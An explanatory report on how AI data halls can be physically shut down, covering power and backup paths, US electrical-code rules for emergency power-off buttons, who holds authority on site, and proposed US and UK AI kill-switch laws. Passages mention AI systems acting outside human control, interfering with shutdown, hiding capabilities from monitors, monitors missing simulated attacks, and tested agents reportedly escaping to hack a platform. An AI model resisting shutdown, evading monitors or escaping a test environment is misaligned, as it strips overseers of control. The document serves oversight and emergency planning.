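# Emergency power-off and physical shutdown of AI data halls

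## How an AI data hall gets its power and cooling

An AI data hall is a room or section of a building that holds racks of computing equipment and has its own power distribution and cooling. An emergency power-off (EPO) is a control, usually a button by the exit, that disconnects all the computing equipment in the hall, or in one zone of it, at once. People can also shut down a hall piece by piece, by opening circuit breakers at the racks or on the overhead power rails, or they can disconnect the whole site from the grid and its own generators. All of these methods physically cut the power and don't depend on the software running on the racks.

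Four situations call for such a cut: a fire, a person in contact with a live conductor, water or leaking coolant around live equipment, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot stop it by ordinary means. In the first three, the electricity itself is a hazard. Pausing a training run leaves the equipment live, so nobody should spend time on software first.

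In a loss-of-control incident, the danger lies in what the machines compute, and operators start with software. A command can stop one AI agent and leave every other job running, and an operator can usually reverse it in minutes. Cutting the power stops everyone's work in the zone and puts hardware at risk. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes some of the software controls that operators can use before cutting power. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, and responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has a product that halts a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. Monitoring is the weak point. Anthropic reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, its monitor missed 20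 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Cutting the power is for cases where the software commands have failed or nobody can trust the screen that reports their success.

### A model hall

To keep the numbers simple, the discussion below uses an invented 48 MW hall, called the model hall. It has 400 racks at 120 kW each, divided into four electrical zones of 100 racks and 12 MW each, and is one of ten such halls on a campus.

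NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200, a rack of 72 AI processors, is the source of the 120 kW figure, which is approximate. Newer racks draw more. Lenovo lists 135 kW for the successor, the GB300, with peaks up to 155 kW depending on the workload. The generation after that, Vera Rubin, is in full production according to NVIDIA, and GIGABYTE specifies up to 240 kW per rack. The model hall is therefore at the low end for 2026. With the same number of GB300 racks, it would draw 54 MW. With Vera Rubin racks it could draw 96 MW, or the same 48 MW would power only 200 of them. Currents and heat in a new hall will be higher than the worked figures, and uncooled equipment will tend to overheat sooner.

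### From the grid connection to the chip

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that sites needing more than 100 MW should connect to the high-voltage transmission network. The model campus needs far more than that, with 480 MW for the racks alone. A substation on or near the site lowers the supply to medium voltage, which ranges from above 1,000 V of alternating current (AC) up to the transmission range. Switchgear, a row of cabinets holding large breakers, then divides the supply among the halls.

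*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional route from there. A transformer lowers the voltage to 480 V in the United States, or 400 V in Europe and Asia. The current then enters the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that keep the load running when the incoming supply fails. One converter in the UPS turns AC into direct current (DC) and charges the battery, and another turns DC back into AC for the hall. In the common "online" arrangement, all the power constantly passes through both converters, so the battery is already connected when the incoming supply fails.

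Power passes from the UPS through a distribution unit to the busway, an enclosed overhead rail. Racks draw from the busway through plug-in tap-off boxes, each with a breaker. At 480 V, a 120 kW rack draws about 144 amperes and a 12 MW zone about 14,400. A single transformer or busway would not ordinarily carry that much current, so a zone of this size uses several of each. Opening one busway's breaker therefore shuts down only part of the zone.

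Inside the rack, power shelves convert the AC to DC at about 50 V and put it on a bus bar, a copper conductor that feeds every tray of computers. At that voltage, delivering 120 kW takes 2,400 amperes. Converters on each tray step the voltage down, typically to around 12 V, and regulators next to the processor reduce it to about 1 V.

The GB200 rack has eight 33 kW power shelves. NVIDIA describes the arrangement as N+N, meaning half of the shelves can carry the whole load. The rack needs 120 kW, and four shelves supply 132 kW. If a hall feeds each half from a separate busway, opening the breaker on one busway leaves the rack computing at full speed.

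### Backups, and where a cut has to fall

Other power sources join this path at several points. Standby generators, mostly diesel, connect at the switchgear ahead of the UPS and start when the grid fails. Large batteries can also connect at the switchgear. Some sites have permanent generation, such as gas turbines or fuel cells, which runs every day and may be the main supply. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that since December 2025 the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, has required data centres of 10 MVA or more (roughly 10 MW) to provide on-site or nearby generation. It also reports that PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, plans a faster route to connection for data centres that provide their own. "On-site generation" here means any power source on the site besides the grid, including standby generators and batteries.

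The power path also has batteries at its far end, inside the racks. A rack battery connects to the rack's DC bus and powers that rack alone for seconds to minutes. Capacitors on the same bus cover shorter dips in power.

The takeover times below come mostly from Mohammadi and colleagues; durations vary with how the owner sized the equipment.

| Source | Where it joins | Takes over in | Carries the load for |
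|---|---|---|---|
| Rack battery | DC bus inside the rack | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| UPS | Between transformer and busway | Under 20 milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Large site battery | Switchgear | A few seconds | About 1 to 4 hours |
| Standby generators | Switchgear ahead of the UPS | Seconds after the outage | Hours, while fuel lasts |
| Permanent on-site generation | Site switchgear | Already running | As long as fuel arrives |

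Engineers installed every item in that table to keep the hall running through a loss of power, and the equipment responds the same way whether a storm or a person caused the loss. If someone opens the model campus's grid breaker to stop a hall, the UPS picks up the load within one cycle of the alternating current. The generators then start and take over from the UPS, or a site battery does, and the racks keep computing throughout. A cut stops the racks only if it is downstream of every source still running, meaning on the chips' side of the point where each source connects.

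The same behaviour has already occurred on the grid by accident. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a transmission fault in Virginia after which several data centres moved to backup power, abruptly removing 1,500 MW of load from the system, as much as the racks of 31 model halls draw. To the grid operator this looked like a mass switch-off, although the data centres had only changed their source of supply.

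Opening the UPS output breaker is much more effective because it cuts off the grid, the generators and the UPS battery together. The zone stops at once if its racks have no batteries. A rack with its own battery keeps running until that battery runs out, unless someone isolates it inside the rack.

This last complication is growing. Lee and colleagues note that batteries in the racks can replace the central UPS altogether and may save about 10% of the energy used in the power delivery system. For racks approaching 1 MW, manufacturers are moving to 800 V DC, since a 48 V bus would have to carry about 20,000 amperes. The power supplies and batteries then move into a separate power rack beside the computing rack, and the useful place to cut power becomes the link between the two. In a later step, the busway itself carries DC and a large battery connects directly to it. Song and colleagues warn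 that DC distribution is less able to interrupt faults than AC and needs more rigorous protection design. NVIDIA also advertises 20 times more energy storage inside the Vera Rubin rack. This storage is meant to keep power steady rather than provide backup, but it still holds energy on the chip's side of the breakers. Anyone who plans a shutdown needs the drawings of the particular hall, because two halls with identical computers can have their batteries in different places.

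### From the cold plate to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Liquid from pipes that run up and down the rack flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the processors. The warm liquid returns to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which pumps liquid through the racks and uses a heat exchanger to pass the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. The building loop carries the heat to chillers (refrigeration machines) and to cooling towers, which release it outdoors.

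Some halls have no chillers. Lenovo says direct water cooling may make chillers unnecessary because the water does not have to be very cold. The Vera Rubin rack accepts liquid at 45°C.

In the GB300 rack, liquid carries about 90% of the heat and air carries the other 10%, cooling the drives and some other components. With the same split, the model hall would send about 43 MW into liquid and 5 MW into the room's air. Supermicro (2025) offers a 250 kW CDU that has two pumps and fits inside a rack, and a 1.3 MW CDU that stands in the row. The model hall would need 34 of the larger units, not counting spares. A bigger unit in GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin system moves 1.8 MW and has a spare pump and two separate power feeds. Cooling therefore has its own backups, which at some sites include tanks of chilled water that can supply cooling for minutes to hours.

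The pumps, fans and chillers also use a lot of electricity. Song and colleagues put cooling at as much as 10 to 20% of total power consumption. For the model hall, that would mean roughly 5 to 12 MW on top of the racks' 48 MW, ignoring other losses. The electrical code determines whether one button has to cut the cooling along with the racks.

A processor's power draw can change in well under a second, but the cooling loops take much longer to respond. The time that equipment keeps working after it loses power or cooling is called its ride-through. Electrical ride-through depends on batteries. Equipment has thermal ride-through because liquid and metal absorb some heat, and how long it lasts depends on how much liquid is in the loop, whether the pumps are still running and how hard the processors are working.

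### Three meanings of "off"

Someone who reports that a hall is off may mean that the computation has stopped, that the equipment is de-energised, or that the AI system no longer exists, so the person who ordered the shutdown needs to know which.

A software pause stops computation but leaves every conductor in the hall live. Each tray in a GB200 rack has a small management controller, separate from the main computer, with its own network connection. Controllers of this kind normally stay on while the tray has power, and an administrator can use them to restart the machine remotely. In a loss of control, the urgent aim is to stop the computation, but a single command can restart a hall in this state.

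De-energised means disconnected from every source of electricity, including batteries, and tested to confirm it. A medic or firefighter needs the equipment to be in this state, and dark screens and silent fans are not evidence that it is. A rack on a dead busway may still have a charged battery on its bus bar. Mohammadi and colleagues describe UPS designs that can send battery power back towards the grid, so the supply side of a UPS may be unsafe even when the grid breaker is open. Whoever tests the conductors has to treat them as live from either end until the meter shows otherwise.

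Neither condition removes the AI system. Its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, can sit on solid-state drives, which keep their contents without power, so the system can load again when power returns. A single GB200 compute tray has four data drives of 3.84 terabytes each. The system may also be running in the nine other halls on the campus, or have copies elsewhere. Axios points out that very capable systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown technically relatively straightforward as long as the AI stays inside data centres. They think it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely to personal computers and other machines.

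## Where the emergency power-off button comes from and what the rules require

A data hall in the United States can lawfully have no emergency power-off (EPO) button, so anyone who plans to use one to stop a hall should first check that the hall has one. Whether it needs an EPO depends mostly on how its builders ran the cables. This link between the button and cable rules goes back to a fire in 1959 and, by some accounts, to how IBM wanted to wire its early computers.

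### The Pentagon fire and the first standard

On 2 July 1959 a fire broke out in a basement computer room at the Pentagon, where an Air Force statistical agency kept its machines and magnetic tapes. According to Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005), it burned for more than five hours and scorched 4,000 square feet. The room had no sprinklers, and the county fire department got the call more than half an hour after the first alarm. Crews had breathing apparatus that lasted only 30 minutes, and they needed ten minutes to reach the fire and ten to get out. About 300 firefighters attended, and more than 30 went to hospital.

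The computers were a total loss, according to WETA's *The Pentagon Goes Up in Flames, 1959* (2015), which draws on newspaper reports of the time. IBM owned and insured them, and leased them to the Pentagon. The fire also destroyed 7,000 tapes of classified data. N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Secrets Lost in Big Fire* put the damage at $30 million the day after the fire, while the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the US body that publishes fire and electrical codes, put it at more than $7 million.

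Officials first blamed the fire on an electrical defect, but later traced it to a temporary light bulb that a workman had left on, which ignited a fibreboard ceiling. A power-off switch for the computers would not have prevented the fire. At most, it could have removed a source of heat and a shock hazard once the room was burning.

The NFPA responded with a standard for protecting computer rooms, now called NFPA 75. NFPA members adopted it tentatively in 1961 and officially in 1962, "primarily as a result of the Pentagon fire", according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Updates, changes to NFPA 75 affect data centers*. Richard Schlosser, a data-centre designer, spent a week in a Massachusetts library researching when the switch entered the electrical code. He told TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* that he traced it to the Pentagon fire.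 By his account, Congress asked the NFPA for rules to protect data centres, and those rules included a kill switch at the computer console. Today the requirement is in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), which the NFPA also publishes, as NFPA 70.

### Equipment or firefighters

People in the industry disagree about what the switch was originally for. In *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a post to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2021) traces it to construction specifications that IBM published in the 1950s. He writes that IBM wanted to use alternative wiring methods in its mainframe rooms, and insurers wanted to protect machines that could cost more than the building around them. *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)*, another post to the list, also says that IBM recommended the switch to the NFPA to protect property.

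IBM did advise customers on their buildings. IBM's *RAMAC 305 Installation Manual* (1959) lists fire protection among the matters to plan for before a machine arrives, though that falls short of recommending a power-off switch. Later IBM site guidance recommends putting the remote control for the computers' main power near the console operator and the main exit doors, beside the switch for the air conditioning. But this guidance already cites Article 645, so it doesn't establish whether IBM's advice came before the rule.

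The scope of NFPA 75 also suggests that the aim is to protect property. UL Solutions (2024), a product-testing company, describes the standard as setting minimum requirements for protecting computing equipment and its rooms from fire damage, including smoke, corrosion, heat and water. The Pentagon reports also fit this reading, since they describe firefighters overcome by smoke and fumes but don't mention electric shocks, even though the crews stood in hose water among the machines.

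Electrical designers and the fire service hold the opposing view. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* argues that Article 645's special requirements are mainly meant to keep fire crews from being injured or electrocuted. If a firefighter trips the main breaker, as in an ordinary building, the backup supplies may simply take over, and nobody has time to study a wiring diagram during a fire. An installation guide from RCA (1967), a rival computer maker, recommends a remote power-off device in the machine room "as a safety precaution" but does not specify whose safety it means.

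The evidence better supports protecting property as the button's original purpose, although much of it consists of engineers' recollections decades later. Protecting firefighters is now the stronger reason to keep the button, because a room with backup power may still be live after the main breaker is opened. The distinction matters because an owner can reasonably accept more risk to its own equipment in exchange for fewer outages, but not more risk to firefighters' lives.

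### The bargain in Article 645

Many computer rooms have a raised floor, with cables and cooling air sharing the space underneath. A space that carries air like this is called a plenum, and the moving air can spread smoke from burning cables. The NEC's ordinary rules therefore restrict the materials builders can use there and require them to fasten cables in place, which is a nuisance in a room where staff constantly move equipment.

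Article 645 offers a way around those rules. As EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* sets out, builders may run certain flexible conduits through the plenum without securing them, and they get more freedom with communication cables. In exchange, the room has to meet six conditions:

- It has a means of disconnecting power that complies with section 645.10.
- It has its own heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system, or shares one that has dampers to seal the room off from fire and smoke.
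- All the computing and communications equipment is "listed", meaning that a recognised body has approved the product.
- Only the people who need to operate and maintain the equipment have access.
- Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate the room from the rest of the building.
- The room contains no electrical equipment or wiring unrelated to its operation.

If a builder follows the ordinary wiring rules throughout, Article 645 does not apply, and neither does its requirement for an EPO. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 admits that he enforced 645.10 for years without checking whether the project used Article 645's relaxed wiring rules. None of the designers who argued with him pointed out the mistake. Some halls therefore probably have buttons that the code never required.

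Builders of AI halls may also benefit less from installing an EPO in exchange for relaxed rules. In the model hall, power arrives on overhead busways and liquid carries away most of the heat, so there is less reason to run loose cables through an air space under the floor. A designer who doesn't need the relaxed rules has no reason under the code to install an EPO.

Other rules may still require an emergency power-off (EPO) switch. A US military security checklist, published by STIG Viewer (2013), calls for a labelled one with a protective cover near the entrance of large computer rooms. A customer or insurer can impose a similar condition by contract.

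### What section 645.10 requires

If a room opts into Article 645, section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones of it. The room also needs a similar means of disconnecting its dedicated HVAC systems, and operating the HVAC disconnect must close the fire and smoke dampers. "Approved" means acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction, usually the local building inspector or fire marshal. The owner can comply in two ways, which the code labels (A) and (B).

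Under 645.10(A), the room has remote disconnect controls, the code's term for what most people call the EPO. Each control operates the disconnecting device through a relay or equivalent. The controls for computing power and HVAC must be grouped and marked. A single control for both is allowed but not required. The owner may also protect the controls against unintentional operation, for example with a cover over the button.

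Two halls can therefore comply with the same rule and respond differently when someone presses the button. In one, the button stops both the racks and the air conditioning, while the other has a separate button for the air conditioning next to the first. The model hall could also have one control for all 48 MW or four controls for zones of 12 MW each. The label shows which equipment a button is supposed to cut, and staff should know this before an emergency.

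Section 645.10 refers to HVAC and air movement but does not mention the pumps in a liquid-cooling system's coolant distribution unit, so a local authority may have to decide whether the section covers them. In a public suggestion the NFPA published for the next edition of NFPA 75, a fire protection engineer who works with supercomputers and liquid-cooled systems asks the committee for more guidance because computing is changing.

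### The operators' campaign and the 2011 exception

Before 2011, the code required a control at each principal exit door. Data-centre operators disliked this because people pressed the buttons by accident. In 2007, a group from two industry organisations, AFCOM and the Uptime Institute, began working to change the rule. They researched the rule's history, found contacts inside the NFPA and travelled around the country to persuade members of its code panels. Large companies had already tried to use their influence with the NFPA and failed.

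Schlosser, who served on the campaign's committee, told TechTarget that the fire service felt giving up the button was "a big step backwards from a life safety perspective." The campaigners offered two substitutes. An owner could move the control away from the exits into a locked room that firefighters could enter, much like an elevator closet, or keep a trained supervisor on duty 24 hours a day to meet the crew and shut the hall down before anyone went in with axes and hoses.

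The proposal cleared its last opportunity for objections at an NFPA meeting in June 2010 and went into the 2011 code. Both substitutes survive. Owners can negotiate the location of the control with the local authority, so a hall may have an EPO even though there is nothing on the wall beside the exit. They can also do without remote controls altogether under 645.10(B), if the hall is a "critical operations data system" and meets five conditions:

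- The owner maintains an approved procedure for removing power and air movement from the room or zone.
- Qualified people are continuously available to advise emergency responders and show them how to disconnect the equipment.
- The room has a fire detection system that senses smoke.
- It has an approved and suitable fire suppression system.
- The cables under any raised floor meet stricter rules.

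The broad definition of a critical operations data system covers equipment that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial AI operator could argue that it needs business continuity, although EC&M advises that the local authority should approve the classification along with the other conditions.

This exception replaces a button with people and a procedure. For it to work, someone who knows the current layout must be present, even on a holiday night, and able to reach the breakers despite whatever is wrong in the building. A button can fail mechanically or electrically, but it doesn't depend on who is on shift.

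### The 2023 and 2026 codes

The NFPA revises the NEC every three years, and each state or locality chooses when to adopt a new edition. TechTarget expected the 2011 change to take one to three years to reach local law. The rules for a particular hall therefore depend on where it is and when it was approved.

The 2026 edition rearranges these requirements without changing their substance. In the 2023 edition, the six conditions were in section 645.4. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024), from the panel's October meeting, deletes that section and moves the conditions to 645.5. The five conditions in 645.10(B) stay the same in substance, with new cross-references. NFPA's earlier working draft, from January 2024, requires the grouped controls to be "marked" rather than "identified", because the code defines "identified" in another sense. A memo from Caldwell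 (2025), in *NEC Second Draft Correlating Committee and Ballot to Forward FINAL Ballot Results*, records that the committee approved the 2026 code for the next stage. Because drafts can change, anyone who has to prove compliance should check the printed edition that the local authority has adopted.

The October draft is stricter about modular data centres, which arrive as prefabricated units. It requires every unit to have a means of disconnecting the electronic equipment in accordance with 645.10, and a similar means for dedicated HVAC, whether or not the builder used the relaxed wiring rules. A unit can presumably still qualify for the critical operations exception, because that is part of 645.10.

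### UPS units, batteries and generators

TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes the button as cutting all power, including power from UPS units, batteries and generators. Some installations may do that, but the code requires less.

Section 645.11 covers a UPS installed inside the computer room. Its supply and output circuits must comply with 645.10, and the disconnecting means must also disconnect the battery from its load. Otherwise, pressing the button could cut the grid supply and leave the racks running on the battery. If the UPS is in a separate electrical room, the EPO must still cut power to the computing equipment, but the UPS itself can remain live. A firefighter who moves from the hall into that room can't assume the button has made it safe.

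Sources of up to 750 volt-amperes are exempt, whether the power comes from a UPS or from a battery circuit built into the equipment. A battery that can carry a 120 kW rack delivers at least 160 times as much, so the exemption does not cover it. But the wording is unclear about whether a battery inside a rack counts as a UPS. The owner should get the inspector's answer in writing, then test whether the EPO isolates the rack batteries.

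Article 445 requires a means of disconnecting generators, but Article 645 does not require the EPO to stop their engines. If the EPO cuts power downstream of the generators, they may start and keep running after a press while the hall stays off. The sound of running generators shows that part of the site still has a live source, but it doesn't prove that the EPO failed.

The button is also not the disconnect. According to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*, the 2026 code allows a remote control to operate the main switch on a building's incoming supply but does not accept the control as the switch itself. The distinction is also useful at the door of a data hall, because a pressed button shows only that someone asked for a cut, and staff have to confirm at the breakers that it happened.

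### Automatic cuts under the fire rules

A hall without an EPO may still lose power automatically in a fire if it has a system that floods the room with gas to put the fire out. According to EC&M, the 2013 edition of NFPA 75 required power to all electronic equipment to shut off when such a system activated, unless the owner's risk analysis justified keeping it on. Any ventilation that would carry the gas out of the room also had to stop. The current edition dates from 2024, so an operator should check its wording before relying on the 2013 rule.

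NFPA 75 becomes law only where a jurisdiction adopts it, but insurers also use it to approve computer rooms, so a hall may follow it even where the law doesn't require it. Separate ventilation codes can require smoke detectors to stop air handlers. If the fans have stopped but the racks are still running, a detector may have stopped the fans automatically.

### Britain and France

Outside the United States, the duty to provide a cut-off is often more general. In Great Britain, the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require suitable means of cutting off the supply to equipment and isolating it where this is necessary to prevent danger. They do not require a button at the door of a computer room, so the designer and the employer have to judge whether the danger justifies one. French workplace law also requires emergency cut-off devices that people can reach quickly, but for electrical installations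 in general, not specifically for computer rooms. Neither country's requirement depends on the American option of installing an EPO in exchange for less strict wiring rules. A company that operates in several countries can't assume that its American layout, or an American firefighter's expectations, will apply elsewhere.

### Two halls, two doors

Suppose two copies of the model hall stand on the same US campus. Hall A follows the relaxed wiring rules in Article 645 and has remote controls under 645.10(A). Hall B follows the ordinary rules, and its owner has chosen not to install an EPO. Smoke is coming from one zone in each hall.

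At Hall A, the firefighter finds marked controls at the door or in a nearby room that the local authority has approved. One press cuts 12 MW and leaves the other 300 racks running if each zone has its own control, or cuts all 48 MW if a single control covers the room. Either the same press or a separate control in the same group stops the HVAC, and the dampers close.

Hall B may have no emergency power-off button. Opening the campus's main breaker would not shut down the racks because the backup supplies would keep them powered, so someone has to go to the electrical rooms and open the right breakers downstream of the UPS. If each busway carries up to 4,000 amperes, a zone drawing 14,400 amperes needs four busways, or eight if a second set can carry the full load when the first set fails. With eight busways per zone, a person would have to open eight breakers for the burning zone or 32 for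 the whole hall, and missing one could leave racks live.

A hall that uses the critical operations exception falls between the two:

| Design | What Article 645 requires | What the firefighter finds |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed wiring with remote controls | Marked controls for computing power and dedicated HVAC | A button at the door or in an approved room |
| Relaxed wiring with the critical operations exception | An approved procedure and qualified people available at all times | Someone who knows which breakers to open |
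| Ordinary wiring | Nothing | Possibly no button and no guide |

Hall B can therefore be harder to shut down than a hall that qualified for the exception. Article 645 requires the exempt hall to have trained people ready but does not require this of Hall B. Its owner can fix this cheaply by adopting the same procedure and keeping a breaker list where the fire crew will arrive.

### A fire rule applied to AI

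These rules deal with fire, smoke and the safety of people and property. None requires a switch for stopping a computing workload, and proposed laws on AI shutdown are separate from the building codes. An inspector can approve a hall that has no single control for its racks, even if the AI systems inside could be dangerous, because inspectors don't consider what the racks compute.

The fire equipment is also useful if operators lose control of an AI system. A button that disconnects every rack in a zone works whatever the reason for pressing it, and the staff who must be available to firefighters under 645.10(B) know how to cut the power for other reasons too. But their approved procedure may begin with a fire alarm and may not authorize them to act on a call from an AI safety team. The procedure also covers only one room or zone, while the AI system may be running in several. An AI developer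 that wants a one-press stop for its racks has to specify it when it builds or leases the hall, and has to add loss of control to the procedure.

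## Who may order a shutdown and who on site may carry it out

Most people who can reach a data hall's breakers have no authority to shut it down over what its computers are running. The AI developer's safety team, who would make that judgement, may work in another city. An order to cut the power in a loss of control therefore has to pass from that team to the site staff, often through a landlord, and anyone along the way who doesn't know whether they may act can delay it.

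### Site staff, owners and tenants

The technician on shift is usually the person nearest the button. Their authority comes from their employer, through the site's procedures and their own training. If a colleague is touching a live conductor, the technician should cut the power at once without asking anyone, and a good site procedure makes this explicit. A request to stop an AI system is different because the technician could lose their job either for cutting 12 MW on a stranger's word or for refusing a genuine order.

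If the hall has no EPO button, the technician also needs the right qualifications to open the breakers. Anyone can press a button safely, but a large breaker can fail explosively while someone operates it (an arc flash). US electrical safety practice and Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations limit dangerous switching to people with suitable knowledge or training. If nobody on the night shift is qualified, permission to open the breakers is of little use.

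The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers access to the shutoff in control PE-10 of Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The organisation must be able to shut off power to the systems or components it has specified, and must place the switches within reach of authorised staff and protect them from unauthorised activation. NIST includes PE-10 in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. A private AI company might have to follow it under a federal contract, or might choose to.

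Under PE-10, each organisation decides who is authorised. A cover over the button prevents accidental presses, but it doesn't stop a hoax caller from persuading the technician to lift it. Protecting the button therefore includes checking who is giving the order.

The site operations lead normally has wider authority than the technician, including over planned switching, and should know which racks each breaker feeds. But the lead's job is to keep the hall running, and they may be asleep when the call comes. A deputy needs the same written authority, or the technician will wait for the lead.

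Many owners also run a remote operations centre that monitors power and cooling at several sites around the clock. Its staff can order a shutdown if the owner has delegated that authority, and at some sites they can open the breakers remotely. But the centre relies on networked sensors and software commands, which staff may not be able to trust in a loss of control. They should therefore also be able to give the order by voice to someone standing at the breakers.

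In a shared building, the AI developer may be a tenant. Tenants can generally switch off their own racks, while the landlord controls the breakers upstream. Suppose a developer rents two of the model hall's four zones. If each zone has its own control, the landlord can cut the developer's 24 MW and leave the other tenants running. If one control covers the hall, the same order also cuts the other tenants' 24 MW, and the landlord will want to know who pays for their losses. The lease should settle that in advance, along with whether the tenant can demand a cut, which of its staff may do so, and how quickly the landlord must respond.

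### Fire officers and the utility

The incident commander, the fire officer in charge at the scene, doesn't need the owner's permission to order a shutdown. The International Fire Code, a model code that many US states and cities adopt, gives this officer broad authority to direct operations at a fire or another emergency that threatens life or property. It also lets fire officials authorise disconnecting a building's utilities to make emergency work safe or to remove an immediate hazard. In England and Wales, section 44 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters do anything they reasonably believe necessary to put out a fire or protect life or property from it.

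If the hall is burning, a fire officer can order the power cut, whatever the racks are computing. The officer's authority is much less clear when the hall is physically sound but the developer reports a loss of control over an AI system. There is no hazard at the scene, and fire officers aren't trained to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the fire service to shut down a hall over a loss of control.

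Even in a fire, legal authority to cut the power doesn't mean the crew knows which breakers to open, as shown by the long delay in cutting it at OVH's burning data centre in Strasbourg in 2021.

The utility's authority comes from its connection agreement with the site and from grid rules. It can disconnect a customer that endangers the network or the public, and a fire officer can ask it to do so. But it normally controls only its own equipment, so it can't shut down a hall that has its own batteries and generators. Its control room staff would also have no way to judge a telephone call about a runaway AI system, and would probably want the request to come from a known contact at the customer or a public authority.

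### The shutdown at an Amazon data centre in the Emirates

A fire service shut down a large Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) reports that objects struck the building at about 4:30 pm local time, causing sparks and a fire. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* notes that Israel and the United States were striking Iran at the time and that Iran was retaliating, although AWS did not identify the objects.

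At 5:19 pm AWS told customers about a "localized power issue" in one of its Availability Zones, groups of data centres with independent power and network connections. At 9:41 pm it explained that the fire department had shut off power to the facility and its generators while fighting a fire. AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, and expected to need several hours after that to restore connectivity.

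At 6:01 the next morning it had no estimate for when the power would return. At about 4:30 pm, 24 hours after the strike, CRN reported that some systems were recovering but the power was still off.

The crew cut off the generators as well as the incoming supply, so the generators couldn't restart the racks. AWS did not explain how the crew did this or how long it took, so the incident shows little about how quickly a hall can be shut down. It is more useful as an example of who has authority, because the fire department also controlled when the power could return. By contrast, a company that shuts down its own hall over a loss of control can switch it back on at any time, unless a contract, regulator or court prevents it.

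### The US bill

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws specifically for ordering an AI data hall to shut down, but neither country has passed one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

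The text that Lieu's office posted covers a company only if it operates an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, offers that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Even without such harm, an incident would count if a system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealed a capability from a monitor, or pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first consult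 the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

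The main gap for a data hall is that the order goes to the AI company. A landlord that only rents out space and power would not meet the bill's definition, so the AI company would have to pass the order on, and its lease might not oblige the landlord to act. The bill also does not require a way to cut electricity, so a company could presumably meet the capability requirement with software alone. If the software then failed, carrying out the order would depend on what the company had arranged with the landlord.

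The bill also requires the company to preserve the system's weights and telemetry as soon as practicable after an order. Stored weights would survive a power cut, but logs still in a computer's working memory may not. Before cutting power, a company would have to weigh the evidence it could lose against the harm the system might do while staff saved the logs.

Incidents during structured testing are not covered incidents, which could lead to disputes. Miller, in *Cyber security*, recalls that OpenAI agents undergoing tests broke out and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A company might argue that such an incident is exempt because it began in a test. The government could reply that the exemption ends once the agents leave the test environment. The drafters could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that says whether the exemption covers escapes.

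Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argue that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. One also argues that developers with working controls will release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists new cosponsors from both parties up to 5 October 2026 and no roll-call votes. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

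### The UK amendments

The British proposals, which are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, apply directly to data-centre operators. The bill brings data centres under Britain's cyber-security rules. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 MW for a standalone data centre and 10 MW for one that serves only its owner. The model hall, at 48 MW, exceeds both. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the data centres.

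In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed powers to close data centres hosting AI that poses a critical threat, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the text with him, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let the government make regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them.

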